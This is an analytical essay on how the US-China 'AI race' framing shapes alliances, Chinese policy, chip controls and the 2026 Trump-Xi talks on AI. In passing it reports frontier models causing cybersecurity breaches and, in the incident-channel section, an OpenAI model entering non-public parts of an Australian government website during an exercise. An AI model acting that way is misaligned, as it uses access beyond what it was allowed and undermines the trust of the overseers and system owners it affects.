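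The membership is impressive but leaves gaps in the supply chain. Starr cites an International Monetary Fund ranking in which the top four net exporters of AI hardware are Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia. Of these, only South Korea was on the July list of members. Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, so its absence does not mean it is neutral. Malaysia, however, had just joined a Chinese organisation instead.

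### Europe's third way

European governments want both American chips and less dependence on America. In an August 2025 joint trade statement with Washington, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work to match American rules against technology leaks. Three months later, France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign companies or governments.

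The two policies are more compatible than they seem. Europe cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so a European-owned data centre in Europe will normally run on American hardware. Europeans then control their data and customers, but not their supply of chips. Analysts at Fudan University give the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to provide Microsoft with compute from 200,000 GB300 chips. Under the draft American rule of March 2026, American officials could have examined every site that Nscale used in Europe. The analysts, who have reason to encourage European doubts, compared such data centres to American "enclaves".

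European plans for sovereignty suggest that many European officials see American suppliers, as well as Chinese ones, as a risk, which contradicts Washington's claim to be the safe choice. The plans are not evidence that Europe is moving towards China.

### The countries that signed in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, the day before an annual AI conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation for international cooperation and governance, headquartered in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, which were unlikely to get American technology anyway. They also include Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, which trade heavily with both China and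 the United States.

Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Brunei, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November a Chinese spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38 (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). But 102 countries and international organisations had official representatives at the conference (Shanghai government, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026), so most delegations left without signing.

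China offered these countries practical help. Starr lists 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and wider access to Mazu, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that Beijing presented itself as "speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind", according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A week earlier, at a United Nations meeting, American officials had argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials promoted cheap open models as a public good. The Chinese offer was more useful to governments with few AI companies to regulate.

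Indonesia gave similar reasons for joining. Its government expected cooperation on digital infrastructure, data centres and training, according to MLex. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, so he evidently did not see a race in which Indonesia had to choose a side.

### Pressure to choose

Washington considered asking countries to choose between Pax Silica and a rival initiative. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter warning the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity that taking part in one might be incompatible with joining the other. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), an American official argued that a country could not be a trusted partner in one bloc while taking part in the other, and China replied that forcing countries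 to choose would hold back progress for everyone.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) explains why Washington might hesitate to expel it from Pax Silica. Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Jacob Helberg, who had called for a race to AGI while serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, now ran the State Department's economic policy. He had said in January, when asked about partners with close ties to China, that minerals were less sensitive than chip manufacturing. The two memberships do not obviously conflict, since the Pax Silica declaration is not binding and Kazakhstan's summary of the WAICO agreement contains no promises about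 data, compute or purchases.

| Country | Ties to Washington | Ties to Beijing | Choice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Pax Silica; its own limits on chipmaking machines | Not a WAICO founder | Sided with Washington, quietly |
| UAE | Pax Silica; removed Huawei equipment for chips | Not on the July list of founders | Sided with Washington, for a price |
| India | Pax Silica | Not on the July list of founders | Joined Washington but hedges against dependence on it |
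| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica; supplies uranium | WAICO founder | Hedged openly |
| Indonesia | Buys American chips, now under licence | WAICO founder | Hedged, while denying any conflict |
| Belarus | Little access to American technology | WAICO founder | Sided with Beijing, with few alternatives |

According to an analysis in the same Just Security archive, unpredictable American export policy is leading India to hedge against heavy reliance on American technology. India can do that without joining any Chinese initiative, so its position is easy to misread from a list of members.

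### Does the race hold a coalition together?

Supporters of race framing can point out that, of the more than 50 governments on the two groups' July lists, only Kazakhstan's was on both. Pax Silica also grew quickly while American officials constantly talked about a race, and it attracted India, which has avoided alliances for most of its history.

The members of Pax Silica are mostly rich or have something to sell to the AI industry, while WAICO mainly offers help to poorer countries. Sweden would probably have ignored WAICO even if no American had mentioned a race. Qatar joined Pax Silica because it wanted chips, Kazakhstan wanted to sell minerals, and Japan has its own fears about China. The race framing may have helped their leaders explain the decision at home, but it is hard to find a case where a government gave up something valuable because of the framing alone.

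Washington also did not consistently reward alignment. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, was among the five countries that came under new licence requirements in November. Of the other four, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined WAICO, and Thailand had joined neither group by July. Washington's stated concern about diverted chips explains this list better than a wish to punish countries for choosing China, which would probably have led it to include Kenya and South Africa and leave out Singapore. Singapore's government responded that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and that it did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was discussing the details with American officials and showed no sign of leaving Pax Silica. Membership had not guaranteed Singapore access to American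 chips, but its dependence on them gave it good reason to stay.

Purchases are even weaker evidence than memberships of what governments believe. In an invented example, a ministry can buy a Chinese system for $60 million or an American one for $100 million, and would pay $30 million extra to stay on good terms with Washington. It buys the Chinese system. If American financing cuts the price of the American system to $80 million, the ministry switches, although its opinion of the race has not changed. A government may also run Chinese open models on American chips simply because each is the best it can get, so an observer could not tell which side it favors from its chips or its models alone.

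A government shows its beliefs more clearly when it refuses a cheaper or better offer. Japan came close to this when it restricted its own exporters, because Japanese companies lost sales and Japan got no obvious payment in return. The UAE's removal of Huawei equipment is weaker evidence because the UAE received chips in exchange.

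## How China reads the message and responds

American officials who call AI a race usually assume that China is racing too. That may be true of one kind of race but not another, and Chinese leaders may have different goals from Chinese companies.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself do harm. His later paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" argues that the idea of the US and China racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. In a passage reproduced by Amadori and colleagues, he explains that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but people in China mostly do not describe AI development that way. He adds that the race to AGI is mainly between companies based in America.

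In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in Beijing saw current AI methods as a step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. The leaders mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

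Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still expect the two countries to compete in AI. Their case has to rest on what China does, because a story can be true even if its promoters profit from it.

### What Chinese policy texts ask for

Chinese leaders have published several statements of what they want from AI. The table compares five of them with the four possible goals of a race: building the first AGI, gaining military advantage, spreading the use of AI at home and winning foreign markets.

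| Text | Stated goal | Closest kind of race |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | World leadership in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan | Domestic adoption and foreign markets, with some competition over capability |
| Global governance plan, July 2025 | Safe, controllable and fair AI, and global technical standards | Foreign markets, through standards |
| "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030 | Domestic adoption |
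| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Wide use of AI, more compute, and exploring paths to general AI | Domestic adoption, with a small part on capability |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | AI guided by human wisdom and international consensus | Influence abroad, if any |

According to Transformer, the AI Plus policy is the fullest statement of China's national AI strategy, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*), but its only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths". Even that phrase may sound stronger in English than in Chinese, because the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses.

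China's leaders have reasons to spread AI that have nothing to do with America. The population has shrunk for four years in a row, so factories will need to produce more with fewer workers. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage lay in its many factories, industries and cost-conscious business owners, and "was never about building the largest model." Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. His *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of limits on their industry.

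China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who think of AI this way have less reason to fear coming second, since a country can benefit greatly from electricity without having invented it. In terms of RAND's model, they see a small gap between first and second place, which would make them less willing to take risks to be first, though they might still work hard to catch up.

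The 2017 plan is harder to reconcile with the idea that Americans invented the AI race. Most of it reads like industrial policy, as its critics in the Washington debate have pointed out, but it also contained the first widely noticed promise to come out ahead. The State Council, China's cabinet, set a date for leading the world in AI. American fears of losing an AI race began that year, partly in response.

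By 2025, Beijing's language for foreign audiences was much softer. In July 2025, the same month as the White House's "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang presented a governance plan that called for "global solidarity". *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi spoke in Shanghai a year later of making AI a force for human well-being. At home, Xi put more weight on national strength. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China should become self-reliant in AI and direct it towards practical applications.

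Signalling theory gives Americans a reason to discount China's softer statements. A country that is behind in AI benefits from rules made by consensus, because they would mostly restrain the country in the lead. China would therefore call for such rules whether or not it hoped to overtake America later. Civilian policies are also a poor guide to what the Chinese army wants. The AI Plus targets are better evidence because local officials and companies have to act on them, and these targets suggest that China is focused mainly on adopting AI.

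### Signs that China wants AGI too

CSET found that China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and was pursuing it alongside adoption, contrary to the view that China is interested only in practical uses. The government supports large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists expect the embodied approach to produce an early form of AGI.

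The disagreement is partly about what counts as racing. CSET's evidence shows that the Chinese state pays for research intended to lead to AGI, which contradicts any claim that Beijing has no interest in it. But a government racing to build AGI would probably concentrate its money on the method that seemed quickest. China funds several, some at an early stage, which looks more like a long-term bet. This could still worry Washington, because China would be better placed if language models turned out not to be enough to reach AGI.

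The size of China's AI investment is also weak evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI. Bank of China, a state-owned bank, announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI in early 2025, but AI investment can pay for factory software and data centres as well as AGI research.

Chinese executives are much more explicit. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in Hangzhou in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Wu used the term as researchers do, saying that AGI now seemed certain and was only a starting point for AI that would surpass people and improve itself, according to a translation by aisnackbytes in *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*. The leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI.

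Chinese executives, like American ones, have reasons to exaggerate, and Alibaba's share price jumped after Wu's speech. Spending is stronger evidence of their ambitions. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Yet Moonshot's models came within about three months of the American frontier later that year, so a company can evidently compete with much less money. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of a race mainly between American companies was more accurate for 2025 than it is for the end of 2026.

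Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may be building some of the technology that American hawks fear without believing, as the hawks do, that it will decide everything.

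Chinese officials have mostly discussed very advanced AI as a danger. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a commentator from the party newspaper People's Daily that safety should come first, because people might not understand or control a superintelligence. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's spy chief, warned that AI could threaten the country's political system through "cognitive warfare". Two months later Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, called this warning the strongest language about such a risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

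The Qiushi article did not call for slowing down, and its meaning for policy is uncertain. An official who believes an intelligence explosion is possible might want an agreement with Washington or conclude that China has to get there first. American officials with the same belief have also reached both positions, some favoring an agreement with China and others favoring a race.

Whether China is racing also depends on what counts as a race, and the same test should apply to the United States. The White House did not make AGI a goal in its 2025 Action Plan, and private companies build American frontier AI. If those companies' ambitions are enough to put the United States in a capability race, then Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot put China in one too. If only a government crash programme counts, there is no public evidence that either country is racing. China's leaders are clearly in an adoption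 race and some Chinese companies are in a capability race, but nobody has shown that the leaders have ordered a sprint to AGI.

### How Chinese readers interpret American words

Chinese scholars tend to see more continuity in American policy than Americans do. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, said that the last three administrations differed in emphasis but all treated China as America's most important competitor in AI, according to an article from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The article traces the pressure back to the restrictions on Huawei in Trump's first term. Someone who takes this longer view will learn little from whether American policymakers say "leadership" or "dominance".

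The same starting point affects how analysts interpret concessions. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing that May, describes the approval of H200 sales as a compromise rather than a general softening. In its account, Washington wanted to keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable source of advanced compute. The approvals were a real step away from the strictest containment, but the paper does not take them as a sign that Washington's aims have changed.

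Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said America could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Chinese observers understood this as an attempt to show that asking for talks was not a sign of weakness. They also thought Washington was publicly acknowledging China as a peer for the first time, though Bessent probably did not intend that, since he had also said the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

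Many Chinese commentators, including state media, argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. Bessent had been trying to prevent that conclusion. Global Times wrote that "the United States' panic makes sense", given how good Chinese open models had become. It said Washington no longer expected to force China out of the race and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

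State media write partly to encourage people at home, so these articles are weak evidence of what Xi believes. If he did share their view, an American offer of restraint would be riskier, because in Robert Jervis's deterrence model, a government that sees a concession as a sign of fear asks for more. American officials would then have some reason to keep talking about their lead, even though the same talk might frighten a more defensive government.

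Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, was more cynical. He thought Trump's friendliness was a tactic before the midterm elections and that containment would become more obvious afterwards. The Commerce Department did restrict remote access to American chips within weeks of the vote. The timing fits his prediction, but the Nvidia spying scandal and the administration's internal dispute explain the rule at least as well.

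Other Chinese writers doubt that America is running a sensible race. Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst and considers Chinese AI companies more resilient. A reader who agrees with him has no reason to copy America's rush to develop AI. Chinese writers also use the language of competition. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, describes an escalating "model race" in which the gap between the two countries keeps narrowing. He thinks Washington now treats AI as a tool of national security and is giving up its hands-off approach. He also sees deep conflicts within the American government over who should control the technology.

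Beijing responded politely but distantly to Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence". On 26 September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson kept saying "artificial intelligence", although the White House had announced that China would use "super intelligence" in the two countries' talks. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) also reported that China respected the term, and reported no sign of alarm. Chinese diplomats seem to have understood the term as Trump's preference, not as an announcement that America was racing to build superintelligence as researchers define it.

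The most direct evidence that American words have affected a Chinese debate is a remark reported by Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, because its first line was about a race for global dominance. The pessimistic hypothesis predicts that race framing would have this effect. But the account is secondhand and gives only one person's view, and Beijing still presented its own plan for safe AI that month.

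### Chips: plans, controls or words?

China's actions are better evidence than its commentary, and their timing helps separate the possible causes. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the US imposed export controls in 2022. By one estimate, state-led investment passed $150 billion in the decade from 2014, and the controls cannot have caused the first eight years of that spending.

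The controls do help explain why Chinese companies started buying domestic chips. Despite all the money spent on developing those chips, Nvidia once held about 95 per cent of its market in China. By 2025, after three years of restrictions, Chinese companies made more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the country, according to the Fudan researchers. The two figures may not measure quite the same market, but the change is large. DeepSeek also made its V4 models work on several kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's, which makes it easier for users to leave Nvidia. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the Biden-era limits were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

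The October 2022 controls alone gave Chinese companies enough reason to look for other suppliers, and American speeches add little to that explanation. Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead three weeks before the controls, so nobody can separate the effect of his words from the effect of the controls.

Beijing's caution about the H200 is harder to interpret. By May 2026, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, but few if any had arrived. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". The Fudan researchers replied that he was confusing cause and effect, and blamed the American conditions. Beijing feared that someone could tamper with the chips during the compulsory testing in the United States, and it saw Washington's share of the revenue as a payment to America for the right to build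 Chinese data centres.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Weak demand does not explain the missing orders, because Chinese companies wanted American compute badly enough to rent it in other countries. The conditions and sudden reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Beijing good reasons to distrust the supply. But Beijing could hold out only because Chinese chips had become a usable substitute, which was the purpose of its earlier plans. If Washington dropped the conditions and Beijing still discouraged purchases, Trump's explanation would look much stronger.

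The summer of 2025 is when American statements are most likely to have influenced China's response. In July the White House proposed location checks on chips, and Howard Lutnick talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. By mid-August, the Chinese government had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained a hidden capability, which the company denied. The Australian university UTS (2025) expected China to follow with bans on government and military purchases. It saw the summons as both pressure on Washington in trade talks and a way to make the move to Chinese chips permanent.

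The order of events is consistent with Beijing reacting to American words, because the chips' location features were still only a proposal. But it doesn't prove this, since Beijing also had bargaining reasons to put pressure on Nvidia just after Washington had allowed H20 sales again. The two American statements were a proposal for tracking chips and a boast about making customers dependent. Either would worry a buyer who knew nothing about AGI, and neither was really about winning a race.

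### Secrecy and what outsiders cannot see

China's AI companies are unusually open with their models. Zhou names three leading Chinese models of 2026, from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose complete weights anyone can download. Rivals can study and adapt these models, which a government racing for a decisive secret weapon would presumably not allow. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

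China has shown some signs of greater caution. In early 2025, the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. The advice came soon after both Trump's order on AI dominance and DeepSeek's rise to fame. DeepSeek's success explains the advice at least as well as Trump's order does, since any government might worry more about losing its experts' knowledge once the world had learned how valuable it was.

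Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The qualification matters because published plans may leave out secret goals, and leaders can change their minds between plans. Even a very large programme can stay hidden, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

Frontier AI would be harder to hide in one way, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI at scale would require. That is probably the best public evidence against a crash programme. It is weaker evidence against a smaller project that relied on better algorithms or used part of a commercial data centre. It also doesn't show whether Beijing has a plan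 to take over private clusters in an emergency.

Seeing no signs of a secret Chinese programme should make an American analyst less suspicious that one exists, especially if such a programme would be hard to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst initially sees a 10 per cent chance that China has one. If outsiders would have a 70 per cent chance of noticing signs of it, seeing none should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. If they would have only a 20 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent.

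## The Trump-Xi talks on AI in 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. Race language did not rule out cooperation on AI during those months. Trump kept promising to win the AI race, and his officials restricted China's access to rented American chips, but the meetings still produced a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the US government, an understanding about military decisions.

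### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

For comparison, President Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, since no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war on its own. The principle also left both countries free to use AI in many other parts of their nuclear systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who called the principle an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

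An AI system could sort radar warnings and recommend a response while a human still gave the order. But a president with ten minutes to decide would then depend on AI for nearly everything he knew about the attack.

Biden was also competing with China at the time, and his officials tightened chip controls a month later. The US was therefore already combining rivalry with limited cooperation before Trump's second term.

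### Beijing in May

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the two presidents agreed at the May summit to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese accounts use almost the same words. Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance thought the meeting had also helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

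The shared phrase did not commit either country to anything specific on AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, the specialists consulted were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

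### Washington in September

By September there was more to discuss. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) recounts how American developers had disclosed a series of cybersecurity breaches by their own frontier models. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer, and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely.

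Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials the weekend before Xi arrived. He said more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" was very important. He apparently saw no conflict between ranking the two countries as competitors and proposing that they cooperate.

After Xi's visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Otherwise the two accounts of the AI agreement hardly differ. China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum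 on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the ministry's one-page statement gave little detail.

Trump called worries about AI safety a "hoax". He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

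These positions are consistent because neither the dialogue nor the channel requires a developer to test a model for longer or delay its release.

### How the incident channel might work

Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what the other government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

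The threshold for reporting is hard to set. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, Washington might have dismissed the incident as a minor testing error, while Beijing might have seen it as an American intrusion into a government system. A low threshold would require officials to report many such cases and reveal weaknesses in their country's models, but with a high one they might not report the incident that the other side was most likely to misunderstand.

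Staffing may also be difficult. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. AsiaOne also reports that American and Chinese experts think leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI incident was an attack.

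The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that those notifications cover the governments' own actions. American companies, however, own the frontier models and give the government access voluntarily. Some recent breaches became known only because the companies reported them. Washington could therefore honour an agreement with Beijing in good faith and still fail to warn it of an incident that no company had reported. Al-Sayed thinks such a channel would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

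A warning that an intrusion was accidental is more believable if it arrives before the other side finds the intrusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think half of all intrusions by American AI agents are accidents. They expect Washington to report 60 per cent of accidents before China notices them, but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. An early warning would then raise their belief that an intrusion was accidental from 50 to 92 per cent. If China finds the intrusion first, the lack of a warning lowers that belief to 30 per cent. Washington will probably then call the intrusion an accident whether or not it was. If it would do so in 95 per cent of accidents and 90 per cent of attacks, its explanation raises the belief only from 30 to 31 per cent, so a channel that officials use only after being caught would do little to reassure Beijing.

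It also would not have helped much with the Chinese ship. The Americans who were preparing to board it did not know that AI had made a mistake, so they had no incident to report.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent set out the American position in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the two countries would cooperate on shared risks while competing for AI supremacy, and "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the planned talks listed neither subject.

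Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. Trump and Xi met anyway on 19 November, for about an hour.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's account of the talks. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said it should always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used "super intelligence" only for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

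According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what this meant. This was a small change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. But the day he spoke to NBC, he also said that he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow them.

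Bessent made the most important claim, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne reports that he considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

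Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one, but it applied to AI in general and is too vague to confirm it. Beijing may have left the agreement out because it was informal, or Bessent may have made a general exchange sound more definite than it was. Until the Chinese government describes it in its own words, the reported agreement is weaker evidence of a joint commitment than the 2024 principle, which Biden and Xi both endorsed.

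The two also differ in content. Bessent's version covers many decisions besides the use of nuclear weapons, but it requires only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than control. For example, a general who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved but not in control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had anticipated this problem in September, when he urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

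The word "major" may exclude some of the most dangerous cases. Large military operations take days or weeks to plan, so requiring a human decision before one begins would place almost no burden on an army. Jiang was more worried about automated cyber defences. One country's system might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Neither country would have launched a major operation, at least at first. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a more precise rule, under which only humans could start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

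Human involvement was not enough to prevent the mistake over the Chinese ship either. People were involved throughout and still came close to boarding the ship. Officials prevented the boarding by checking where the intelligence had come from.

### What the promises would cost to break

Few of the AI commitments are costly signals, because a government could break most of them without losing much. The table includes the trade promises from the same meetings for comparison.

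| Commitment | Cost of breaking it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Little unless someone finds out | Very little, because command systems are secret |
| SI Dialogue | Some embarrassment | Whether meetings take place |
| Incident channel | Loss of trust if a hidden incident becomes known | Whether anyone answers, but not what goes unreported |
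| Exchange of testing methods, expected by Bessent | Very little | What it receives, but not what its rival withholds |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Little unless someone finds out | Very little |
| Tariff cuts and purchases | Lost trade and probable retaliation | Most of it, from customs rates and shipping records |

The trade promises are easier to check than those on AI, and breaking them would have greater consequences. For instance, China agreed in September to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and Washington can check whether the coal ships, but American officials cannot see whether a Chinese commander reads an AI system's recommendation before approving it.

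A promise that is easy to make can still be useful when both sides want the same thing. Yoder made this point about the Cold War hotline, and it applies to the incident channel because even a government set on dominating AI would not want an accidental war. The channel could therefore work even if Beijing learned nothing from it about whether Washington wants domination or defence. It is a way to manage the rivalry, but it would do little to reassure either side about the other's aims.

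Even without a treaty, the governments could make the AI commitments more demanding and easier to check. They could hold regular drills and record how long the other side took to answer. They could also require their own developers to report incidents within a fixed time, with fines for hiding them. A foreign government could read such a law and see whether anyone enforced it. Washington has not set such a requirement, and Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes it unlikely.

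The arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the stability more durable. For that to happen, officials will have to keep meeting even when the presidents are not getting along.

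### Why the two sides talked

Bessent has said that America could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. After Shenzhen he also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If American strength persuaded China to negotiate, China should have made concessions it had previously resisted. There is little sign that it did so on AI. Xi was already calling for human control, and the alert system was an American proposal. The American lead was probably larger in 2024, when the two governments agreed on less. American strength may still have made it easier for Trump to defend the talks at home.

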